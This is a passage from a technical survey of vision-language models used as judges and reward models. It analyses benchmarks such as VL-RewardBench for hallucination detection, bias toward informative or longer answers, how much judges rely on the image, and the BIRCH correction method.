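None of these rewards checks the critic's reasoning against the image. Suppose a critic picks the four-car description of the train because it "reads more clearly", without mentioning the number of cars. The verdict is correct, the format is valid and the reasoning agrees with the verdict, so R1-Reward's formula gives the full 2.0 points. Qiu and colleagues' proxy is also a weak check, because it receives the image and both answers along with the criteria, and so can reach the right verdict even when the criteria are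 poor. That may be why a proxy with additional reinforcement learning, presumably a better judge, was the less useful teacher, at 73.4%.

In one published judgment, R1-Reward chooses between two answers based on style. The question is how many members of a science club went to the zoo fewer than two times. R1-Reward first misreads it as covering only members who never went, then rereads it and corrects itself. Both answers give the right total, 19, and R1-Reward prefers the second for its more detailed explanation. The written reasoning shows that this preference has nothing to do with accuracy, but a training procedure that uses only the verdict loses that information.

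### Whether longer reasoning helps on hallucination pairs

On VL-RewardBench, training critics to reason in writing improved their accuracy more on hallucination pairs than on reasoning pairs. UnifiedReward-Think scored 14.6 points higher than UnifiedReward on hallucination pairs, 72.7% against 58.1%, but only 0.9 points higher on reasoning pairs. R1-Reward's reinforcement stage added 13.4 points on hallucination and 4.8 on reasoning. One might expect the opposite, since a mathematics or science problem gives a judge more steps to work through than a question such as whether a conductor is standing on the platform.

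Longer text does not seem to be the cause. After reinforcement learning, R1-Reward's outputs were about 15% shorter than the base model's. When UnifiedReward-Think skipped the reasoning at test time, it still scored 70.5% on hallucination pairs, 2.2 points lower than with reasoning. Direct answers are also faster, taking the original UnifiedReward about one second, compared with three for an answer with a brief rationale. Among the critics that Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained without reinforcement learning, writing reasons first even lowered accuracy on hallucination.

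Reasoning during training may matter more than reasoning at test time. Yibin Wang and colleagues also ran GRPO on UnifiedReward with verdicts only, and hallucination accuracy rose by one point, to 59.1%. But that version skipped the middle training stage, which alone had brought the reasoning critic to 64.9%, so the comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning. The choice of training pairs may also explain the large gains on hallucination, since R1-Reward trained on RLAIF-V and POVID, two of the datasets from which VL-RewardBench takes its hallucination pairs.

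Another way to use more computation is to ask a critic for several judgments and take the majority verdict. With 15 judgments per pair, R1-Reward's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 89.1% on hallucination and from 64.8% to 73.7% on reasoning. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both categories, though the gain in percentage points was much larger on reasoning.

Experiments with LLaVA-Critic-R1 suggest that learning to reason does not by itself make a model a better judge. Xiyao Wang and colleagues tested four models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained with reinforcement learning to reason about images. Three of them judged worse on VL-RewardBench than Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, and one scored only 29.3%. The version of LLaVA-Critic-R1 that was rewarded only for format also became slightly worse at describing images, with its MMHal-Bench score falling from 3.80 to 3.72. Rewarding correct verdicts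 raised the score to 3.86 and increased accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucination, from 67.9% to 71.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to the training pairs, which require the critic to work out which answer fits the image.

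## How benchmarks measure hallucination judging, and whether it is the weakest category

Developers of both scalar-head reward models and generative critics report accuracy on VL-RewardBench, so its 1,250 preference pairs have shaped opinion about how well these models detect hallucination. Hallucination accounts for 749 of the pairs, reasoning for 318 and general questions for 183. Li and colleagues deliberately looked for difficult pairs, but they used one method for the hallucination and general categories and another for reasoning, so comparing scores across categories is risky.

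### Choosing the pairs

For the hallucination category, Li and colleagues started from every pair in POVID, RLAIF-V and RLHF-V. For the general category they started from 681 pairs in VLFeedback that people had verified, and 6,484 English-language pairs from WildVision, an online demo whose visitors vote on models' answers. In Li and colleagues' conference slides the whole pool comes to about 100,000 pairs. They reduced it in two steps:

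1. **Filtering with small models.** Four models judged the pairs: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each judged every pair three times with the answers in random order, and the majority counted as its verdict. A pair survived only if all four models picked the wrong answer. That left 3,785 pairs, less than 4% of the pool.
2. **Checking by people.** Three of the researchers read the surviving pairs and two more reviewed their decisions. They threw out pairs whose "chosen" answer was actually the worse one, pairs with two wrong answers, pairs that differed only in style, and pairs with unclear images or very specialised questions. That left 932.

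People rejected three quarters of the pairs the filter had kept, which is unsurprising because the filter keeps mislabelled pairs as well as difficult ones. If a dataset wrongly marks the six-car description of the train as the better answer, four competent judges will all disagree with the label, and the filter will keep the pair. Some doubtful labels probably remain, so even a judge that never misread an image would probably score below 100%. When Li and colleagues had several annotators label the same 100 pairs, the annotators' agreement averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

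The annotators also recorded what was wrong with the rejected answer in 895 of the 932 pairs:

| Type of error | Pairs | Share | Example of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 531 | 59.3% | Places a famous Vietnamese bridge in a night-time river scene |
| Recognition (text, position, scene, face) | 184 | 20.6% | Puts a girl and her horse beside a pond when they are in a barn |
| Attribute | 69 | 7.7% | Says two women hold each other's hands when each holds her own |
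| Counting | 60 | 6.7% | Counts six grazing cows when there are five |
| Other | 51 | 5.7% | |

These shares describe the pairs that fooled four small models. They don't show how often vision-language models make each kind of mistake.

Li and colleagues built the reasoning pairs differently, without using a small model to filter them. MMMU-Pro, a set of college-exam questions with images, and MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, have answer keys but no preference pairs. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write answers, then paired answers whose word counts differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o was given the correct solution and drafted a label for each pair, which people accepted, changed or discarded. A correct answer ranked above an incorrect one, and if both were correct, the one with more complete and logical steps ranked higher.

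### Five votes and two averages

In the standard test, a judge receives the image, the question and both answers, along with four criteria: accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance. It writes out its reasoning and picks the better answer. Li and colleagues repeat this five times with the answers in random order and take the majority choice.

The random order matters because answer order can affect accuracy greatly. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, translated VL-RewardBench into 24 languages and ran each pair in both orders. The accuracy of InternVL3.5-2B, a small open model, differed by 55.9 points on average between the two orders, compared with 5.6 points for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B. With random ordering, a judge that always picks the first answer scores close to 50%.

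Taking a majority vote over repeated judgments doesn't always help. GPT-4o's score rose from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven, but Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6 between one vote and five. Li and colleagues conclude that a strategy that works for text may not work for images. The choice of pairs offers a simpler explanation. Voting strengthens a judge's existing tendency. If a judge picks the right answer to a pair 60% of the time, the majority of five independent votes is right 68% of the time, but if it picks the right answer 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Li and colleagues selected most of these pairs because models tend to get them wrong.

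VL-RewardBench reports two summary figures. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, so hallucination pairs make up 60% of the score. The macro average counts the three categories equally. GPT-4o scored 65.8% overall and 62.4% on the macro average, while Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.3% and 33.9%. Papers that quote "VL-RewardBench accuracy" without saying which average they use can differ by several points for this reason alone.

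### The claim that hallucination is the weakest category

Li and colleagues tested 16 general-purpose models, none of them trained as a judge. These are the results for ten of them, all released in 2024:

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6% | 19.1% | 51.1% | Hallucination |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 32.2% | 20.1% | 57.1% | Hallucination |
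| Pixtral-12B | 35.6% | 25.9% | 59.9% | Hallucination |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1% | 32.8% | 58.0% | Hallucination |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 34.5% | 58.2% | Hallucination |
| InternVL2-8B | 35.6% | 41.1% | 59.0% | General |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | General |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6% | 57.3% | 61.7% | General |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | General |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8% | 72.5% | 64.2% | General |

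Hallucination was the lowest category for 7 of the 16 models. For the other nine, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both Gemini models, the general category was lowest. The two Gemini models scored highest on hallucination. A few of the differences are too small to be meaningful. Molmo-7B, for example, scored 31.1% on general pairs and 31.8% on hallucination pairs, and the margin of error on the 183 general pairs is about seven points either way. GPT-4o's gap of 18.5 points is far too large to be due to chance.

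Much of the evidence that judges are weakest at hallucination comes from a separate analysis by Li and colleagues. They calculated error rates by type of mistake, treating all the reasoning pairs as one more type. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs and Qwen2-VL-7B on 80.9% of the recognition pairs, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. They concluded that visual perception, not reasoning, is the main bottleneck for these judges.

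GPT-4o-mini did considerably worse than random guessing on the existence pairs. Being unable to make out the image would not explain this by itself. Either something consistently leads the judge to the wrong answer, or the test consists largely of pairs that similar models get wrong, which the filter guarantees.

### What the filter does to the scores

Li and colleagues ran a control experiment that shows how large the effect is. They drew pairs at random from the five source datasets for the general and hallucination categories, in the same proportions as in VL-RewardBench, and gave them to six of the judges.

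| Judge | Random pairs | VL-RewardBench, general and hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.5% | 25.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.6% | 26.2% |
| Molmo-7B | 62.8% | 31.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 67.3% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.0% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2% | 61.6% |

The right-hand column is the unweighted average of each model's general and hallucination scores. About four in five of the 932 pairs come from the three hallucination datasets, so the random sample is also mostly hallucination pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro was therefore wrong about one time in twenty on ordinary hallucination data, compared with more than one time in four on the selected data.

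The filter affects judges unequally. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the filter models, so it had already misjudged every general and hallucination pair in the benchmark. It scores above zero on hallucination (19.1%) only because its verdicts change with the order of the answers and with random sampling. That score is almost useless for estimating how often it detects hallucination. The version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B that Li and colleagues tested is closely related to another filter model, so its 20.1% deserves the same caution.

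Models outside the filter lose accuracy too, because vision-language models share many mistakes. Phi-3.5-Vision was not used to choose the pairs, yet it scored 22.4% on hallucination. Li and colleagues see this as a sign that the filter finds pairs that are hard for vision-language models in general, and the low scores of larger models support this view. But how much accuracy a judge loses depends on how closely its errors resemble those of the filter's four small models, which date from 2023 and 2024. A judge with a different vision encoder or different training data may score higher partly because its errors differ from theirs.

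The reasoning category never went through the filter, so weak judges score near chance on it. Qwen2-VL-7B's 51.1% on reasoning is therefore close to guessing, while its 19.1% on hallucination largely reflects the selection of pairs that judges had already got wrong. The gap between the two scores is weak evidence that it judges reasoning better. The reasoning scores are also biased, since GPT-4o drafted the labels and helped write the answers. It then got the highest reasoning score of all 16 models, 70.5%. The people who checked its draft labels had the answer key, but when both answers were correct, the label depended on which steps seemed more complete, so GPT-4o's preferences could more easily survive the check.

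The general and hallucination categories make a fairer comparison, because their pairs went through the same filter and the same human check. The stronger judges do better on hallucination than on general pairs, but the two categories overlap. Annotators recorded a perceptual error (existence, recognition, attribute or counting) in 844 of the 932 pairs. Only 749 pairs belong to the hallucination category, so at least 95 of the 183 general pairs also contain such an error. One of them asks which way to push a red car to bring it closer to an American flag, and the rejected answer puts the flag on the wrong side of the car. A low general score therefore partly reflects failures to spot hallucinations in answers to less predictable questions. The general labels also began as overall preferences from GPT-4V or website visitors, which can reflect helpfulness as much as accuracy.

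### Scores of newer general-purpose models

Laskar and colleagues tested 22 models on the 25-language version, among them the GPT-5 family and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, all from 2025. Each judge gave a verdict and a brief reason for every pair in both orders, and the score is the average of the two runs. A verdict that their software could not read counted as wrong. These are the category scores, averaged over the 25 languages:

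| Judge | General | Hallucination | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9% | 83.6% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 58.3% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.6% | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.7% | 73.4% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5% | 65.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.8% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.2% | 55.6% | 58.0% |

The general category is lowest for all seven models, and hallucination is highest for four of them. The open models are more informative, because the 2024 Qwen2-VL models from the same family did worst on hallucination. Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 4 billion parameters and no special training as a judge, scored 64.7% on hallucination, compared with 19.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Some of that gain must be real progress, but some of it arises only because Qwen3-VL-4B, unlike Qwen2-VL-7B, was not used to choose the pairs.

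On the English pairs alone, GPT-5 scored 81.7% overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash 78.6% and Grok 4.1 Fast 72.0%. Two low-cost commercial models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 40.2%, about half the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open models Gemma 3 27B and Pixtral-12B scored 50.2% and 43.2%. A general-purpose model's age or maker is thus a poor guide to how well it judges.

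Translating a benchmark is a useful check because it changes the text but not the images. GPT-5's accuracy ranged only from 80.6% to 82.5% across the 25 languages. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 68.8% but scored 62.0% in Kazakh, a loss that must come from how the model handles the text. Poor translation explains some of that loss. When Laskar and colleagues used a weaker translator for the whole benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B's average dropped to 58.1%.

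In one of their hallucination pairs, the question asks for the main objects in a photograph of a dog tied to a park bench. One answer describes the dog, its orange leash, the bench and the grass. The other falsely adds that the bench is inscribed "WATSON BOWL". Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected the invented inscription in English, but in French it preferred the answer that contained it, praising the extra detail and calling the inscription correctly identified.

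The judging instructions contribute to this kind of mistake. Laskar and colleagues' prompt lists "completeness and level of detail" and the avoidance of hallucination as separate criteria, without ranking them. An invented detail makes an answer look more complete to any judge that doesn't check it. If the judge does check it, the two criteria conflict, and the prompt leaves the judge to decide how heavily to penalize one false statement in an otherwise fuller description. A wrong verdict can therefore come from misreading the image or from a different view of what makes an answer good, and pairwise accuracy does not distinguish between them.

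### Does a high score predict better selection?

Li and colleagues also tested whether VL-RewardBench accuracy predicts how useful a judge is in practice. They had Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B each write eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro. Six judges then each picked a winner by comparing the answers in pairs, a form of Best-of-N selection. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Across the six judges, the correlation between VL-RewardBench accuracy and the gain from selection was 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B's answers and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B's.

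These correlations are high, but each is calculated from only six data points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the 0.914 correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect.

Using MMMU-Pro limits the result more than the small sample does. Its questions are multiple-choice and cover subjects such as medicine, business and engineering, and it supplied some of the benchmark's own reasoning pairs. A judge that knows the subject can solve the problem itself and pick a candidate that reaches the same option, without comparing any description with the picture. GPT-4o is better than Qwen2-VL-7B at both college exams and judging descriptions, so the two measures would rise together even if neither skill helped with the other. The correlation is good evidence that VL-RewardBench orders judges by general ability, but not that a judge with a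 high hallucination score will select descriptions with fewer invented objects. Testing that would require counting the invented objects in the selected descriptions, as the RLAIF-V team did with its own scoring method.

### Benchmarks without the small-model filter

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), in *Multimodal RewardBench*, built a larger test at Meta, with 5,211 pairs in six areas, and did not select pairs for having fooled small judges. It has no hallucination category. The closest is general correctness, in which one long answer is right and the other contains a factual, visual or reasoning error. Three annotators judged each of these pairs, and the benchmark keeps only pairs on which they agreed sufficiently. The scores of the three best judges were:

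| Judge | General correctness | Mathematics | Coding | Social bias | Toxicity | Short visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.6% | 68.6% | 65.1% | 76.8% | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5% | 68.9% | 55.5% | 94.5% | 58.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 67.6% | 62.1% | 74.8% | 58.8% | 87.2% |

Yasunaga and colleagues name reasoning and safety as the areas where most judges struggle, and toxicity detection was the lowest score for two of the three judges. But general correctness scores were nearly as low, and were below mathematics scores for all three. Judging visual accuracy was therefore not comparatively easy, though the paper's summary could be read that way.

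The last column also tests visual perception, including the recognition of objects and their positions, and the same judges scored 86% to 87% on it. The difference lies in the form of the answers. A short visual question might have "four" and "six" as its two answers, so a judge only has to count the cars. With two long answers from different models, the judge has to find the faulty statement among many sound ones and decide whether it outweighs the other answer's omissions. The gap of more than 20 points suggests that these judges had more trouble locating an error in a long answer than recognising what was in the picture.

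Two features of the data could also widen that gap. The wrong short answers are machine-generated alternatives to a known correct answer, and some are probably easy to rule out. People also agree less about long answers. All three annotators gave the same verdict on whether a long answer was correct in 75% of cases, even though Yasunaga and colleagues had told them to consider only major errors and omissions.

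MLLM-as-a-Judge, the 2024 benchmark of human grades that Xiong and colleagues used to compare LLaVA-Critic with GPT-4o, draws on established academic tasks such as captioning. Judges agreed substantially with people when comparing two answers. Li and colleagues argue that such questions are too simple to separate newer models, which is partly why they built a harder benchmark. MLLM-as-a-Judge overstates how reliable judges are because its questions are easy, while the harder benchmark understates it, making judges look worse than guessing, because its pairs are the ones that small models failed.

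### Planting errors in a chain of reasoning

Another way to test hallucination judging is to insert errors into otherwise correct text, so that the location of each mistake is known. Ruan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *VLRMBench* with step-by-step solutions to 1,000 visual problems. They first removed every question that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer correctly, with or without the image. An open reasoning model, QVQ-72B-preview, wrote the solutions, GPT-4o split them into steps, and three doctoral-level volunteers checked them. The judge must mark each step as sound or faulty, which is more demanding than choosing between two answers.

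Two of the 12 tasks concern hallucination by name. In the existence task, some steps mention things that are not in the image or overlook things that are. In the attribute task, some steps give an object the wrong size, colour or shape. A separate task covers spatial relationships, such as an object at the top of the image that a step places at the bottom. Position errors are hallucinations too. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which combine how many faulty steps a judge finds with how many sound steps it wrongly flags:

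| Judge | Ordinary errors | Existence | Attribute | Spatial relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models under 10 billion parameters | 37.4 | 22.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.8 | 64.6 | 59.9 | 37.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.8 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 40.8 |

This supports the claim better than VL-RewardBench's category scores do, because the solutions come from the same pool, nobody filtered one task more strictly than another, and judges still found visual errors harder to catch than ordinary ones. Hallucination was not the lowest of the eight step-marking tasks by every measure, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did badly at spotting redundant steps, scoring 41.7 and 53.7. But both scored lowest on the spatial task.

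Some of the gap between tasks comes from the scoring formula if the tasks contain different proportions of faulty steps. The weighted score averages one F1 value for sound steps and one for faulty steps, giving more weight to the rarer kind. A judge that approves every step therefore scores about 9 if one step in ten is faulty and 33 if half are. The small models' averages of 20 to 23 fall between those scores, so many of these models may have done little more than approve everything. Another reason for caution in comparing the tasks is that the spatial task has only 126 samples, against more than 940 for each of the two hallucination tasks.

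*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. Its benchmark, M-JudgeBench, has 3,712 pairs in ten subtasks. None of the subtasks is called hallucination, but one comes close. For that subtask, the researchers took solutions with a correct final answer and had a model alter one visual detail along the way, and the judge has to prefer the unaltered solution. The table compares this subtask with two others, one with a planted flaw in the logic and one that pairs a bare correct answer with a wrong but fully worked solution.

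| Judge | Visual detail altered | Logic altered | Bare correct answer against wrong worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 96.8% | 97.5% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 97.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 95.4% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 4.4% |

On these figures, large models catch nearly all visual errors, and their main weakness is preferring long explanations to short correct answers. But the right-hand column has a selection effect much like VL-RewardBench's. Chen and colleagues built those pairs from questions that none of their answer-writing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved. A judge that cannot solve the problem has little basis for choosing a bare answer over a plausible worked solution, so scores far below 50% are expected.

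The near-perfect scores on altered visual details are also weaker evidence than they look. The two solutions in each pair are nearly identical, so the altered detail is easy to find. In one published example, about a family tree that traces an inherited disease, the altered solution changes an affected daughter to an affected son but still treats that person as female in the rest of the text. A judge could pick the unaltered solution by noticing the contradiction, without looking at the family tree.

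## Whether judges use the image, and how informative text outweighs it

A judge can reject an altered solution without using the image if the solution's text contradicts itself. To find out how much a judge depends on the image, researchers can give it the same preference pairs with and without the image and compare the results.

### Accuracy with and without the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran this test on six general-purpose models. They call the difference the image reliance score:

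image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without the image

The highest score any model reached was about 4 percentage points.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | Score | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% | 0.99 | 61.1% | 57.9% | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% | 1.98 | 56.3% | 53.7% | 2.54 |
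| Llama-3.2-90B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.82 | 59.5% | 55.4% | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 53.3% | 2.89 | 44.8% | 42.6% | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 59.0% | 60.0% | −1.01 | 48.8% | 46.3% | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 65.5% | −0.13 | 56.0% | 54.1% | 1.88 |

The VL-RewardBench figures are not comparable with other teams' because Zou and colleagues first corrected labels they considered wrong. For example, one original label favoured an answer that mentions a single track in the snow, although the photograph shows several.

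A low score does not prove that a judge ignores the image. The text alone can settle many pairs, for instance when one answer fails to address the question, and the image cannot improve a verdict that is already right. Without the image, GPT-4o was right on 65.5% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, so adding the image could have raised its accuracy by up to 34.5 points, but raised it by only one. Some of the pairs it got wrong probably have debatable labels, but a great many would need them to explain so small a gain.

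The score also measures only the net effect, so an image can change many verdicts and leave accuracy about the same. GPT-4o's gain of 0.99 points amounts to about 77 of the 7,756 pairs. The image may have changed only those 77 verdicts, or it may have corrected 800 and spoiled 723. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) uses a measure that would distinguish these cases. Thirteen vision-language models labelled the same items presented as text alone, with a matching image and with a misleading image. The change rate is the share of labels that differ between two of these inputs, whether or not the new label is better. The paper concludes that irrelevant images destabilise judges without informing them.

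Judges depend on images when the text doesn't help them choose. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can choose the best output from competing computer-vision methods, such as two to four versions of an edited photograph, on a named criterion such as sharpness. The best of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the published claim about which output was best on 68.6% of the questions. When the researchers replaced the images with blank tiles or with images from another question, the six judges they tested fell to between 26.9% and 33.0%, compared with 32.2% for random guessing.

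Even where the judges used the image, the criterion they were given made little difference to their accuracy. When Vu and colleagues replaced the named criterion with "Which output is better overall?", the six judges kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy.

Questions also differ in how much they depend on the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a paper on training models to answer visual questions, measures this by having Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without, then comparing the success rates. On a set of questions built to require looking, the average success rate without the image was 0.3%. A benchmark for judges could filter its questions the same way. If choosing between two answers requires the image, a judge that can't see it would score 50% by chance, and GPT-4o's 65.5% is well above that.

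### Informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues then asked what the judges were responding to, if not the image, and concluded that it was informativeness. Informativeness here means how much an answer adds to a minimal reply, such as facts, explanations, context or examples. An informative answer can still be wrong, because each added detail may describe something that is not in the image.

To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers without the image and pick the more informative answer, ignoring correctness. This divides the preference pairs into two groups. In one, the answer that people preferred is also the more informative one. In the other, people preferred the less informative answer, usually because the fuller one contains a mistake. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. These are the results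 on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

| Judge | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

All five judges score well below 50% on the second group of pairs, so something in the more detailed answers leads them to the wrong choice. These pairs may also be harder, because the error in a detailed answer can be small, but difficulty alone would only pull accuracy down towards 50%.

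The benchmark hides the judges' preference for informative answers, because the better answer is the less informative one in only 32% of its pairs. A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score about 68%. Zou and colleagues tested eight judges with ordinary instructions, and all of them scored lower than that. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.6%. When they resampled the pairs so that the less informative answer was better in half of them, the judges' accuracy dropped to around 55%.

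In one pair from VL-RewardBench, two answers describe a photograph of a black cat on a black laptop. The correct answer says that the cat is sprawled on the keyboard and the screen is open. The other describes the cat's attentive ears and its contrast with the "silver computer". Phi-4-multimodal chose the second answer for its detail and listed the silver colour among the details that the correct answer had missed. Yet when it described the photograph separately, it called the laptop black. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in a controlled experiment, where judges could read a detail correctly but didn't apply it to the verdict.

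Informativeness bias helps explain the low image reliance scores. For every model on both benchmarks, the image raised accuracy more on pairs where the better answer was the less informative one. Removing the image also strengthened the bias by up to 18.6 points. The judges therefore make some use of the image, mostly on the pairs where they need it, but not enough to overcome their preference for more informative answers.

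GPT-4o decided which answers were more informative and was also one of the judges, so its own text preferences shaped the two groups and could inflate its bias of 59 points. This problem is probably limited, because human annotators who made the same choice from the text alone agreed with GPT-4o on 91 of 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94 of 100 from VL-RewardBench. Models from other companies also show the bias.

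However, GPT-4o applied broad criteria, including helpfulness and relevance as well as depth and level of detail, so "more informative" comes close to meaning "looks better to someone who cannot see the picture". Preferring such answers is still a serious fault in a judge of hallucination, but this does not prove that extra detail in particular causes it.

### Why length explains only part of it

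More informative answers are usually longer, and language models acting as judges often favour longer answers. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy when the better answer is longer minus accuracy when it is shorter. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, far below their informativeness biases of 59.0 and 40.6.

They also removed the difference in length. GPT-4o lengthened the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding what it already said, with instructions to add no new information. The researchers then kept only the pairs whose answers differed by no more than about five words, and measured informativeness bias again:

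| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, before | After | VL-RewardBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

The bias fell by between a sixth and two fifths when the lengths were equalised. Telling a judge to ignore length, a common precaution, would therefore leave most of the bias in place.

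Padding may make the remaining bias look larger than it is. The shorter answer is usually the less informative one, and padding makes it repetitive. A judge that penalizes repetition would then favor the more informative answer partly for that reason. A cleaner test would use pairs that were equally long to begin with, although such pairs are less common.

### BIRCH: correct the answers first, then compare

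The judges could often answer the questions correctly themselves, so Zou and colleagues first had each judge write its own answer and use it as a reference when comparing the two candidates. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the better answer is less informative, but it fell by 4.6 points on the other pairs, and the overall score dropped from 66.5% to 65.1%.

In one pair, the question is about the make of a car, and the better answer adds that the car is probably electric or hybrid because a charging cable is plugged into it. Gemini 2.5 Flash used its own answer as the reference, but that answer was too short. It said only that the car was a Volkswagen, so the model treated the correct remark about the cable as speculation and chose the other answer.

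Their remedy, BIRCH, builds the reference out of the candidates. Applied to the four-car and six-car descriptions of the train, it would work as follows:

1. **Correct.** The judge receives the image, the question and both answers, and edits each answer separately. It changes "six" to "four", removes anything else that the image does not support, and notes what it removed and why. It leaves correct statements alone.
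2. **Merge.** The judge combines the two corrected answers into one, keeping every valid detail from both. Zou and colleagues call the result the anchor.
3. **Compare.** In a second pass, the judge sees the image, the question, the original answers and the anchor, and chooses the better original answer.

The anchor contains a checked version of each detail in the candidates, so a correct detail no longer looks suspicious just because the reference omits it. GPT-4o improved on both groups of pairs:

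| Method with GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge | All pairs | Better answer is more informative | Better answer is less informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight judges and two benchmarks. The extra writing does not explain the gain, because neither the judge's own answer nor its own caption of the image helped consistently. GPT-4o's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 61.1% to 67.0%, but these figures combine all three categories, so they do not show how much of the improvement was on hallucination pairs.

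BIRCH does not remove the bias. With it, GPT-4o still chose wrongly on more than half of the pairs where the better answer is less informative, and its informativeness bias remained at 44.8 points. One reason may be that the instructions for the final comparison list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and only judging accuracy requires the image.

The method also needs a judge that can find the errors. LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older model with weak vision, gained only 3.3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge. GPT-5 scored the correctness of the anchors and the original answers. The originals averaged 3.1 and 3.2, compared with 3.7 for LLaVA-1.5-13B's anchors and 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

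An error that survives the correction step can do more harm than before, because the judge then treats it as part of a reliable reference. In one failure, a chart gives a TikTok user 5,200 million likes. One answer reports that figure, and the other says 5.2 million and explains how it read the chart. GPT-4o copied 5.2 million into the anchor and then preferred the second answer because it matched. In another failure, the anchor was accurate, but the judge still picked the more informative of two answers about a balloon, although that answer never said what the balloon was filled with.

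BIRCH also roughly doubles the time for each judgment, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B. That matters when a developer ranks many candidates by comparing every pair.

### Adding an explanation to the same answer

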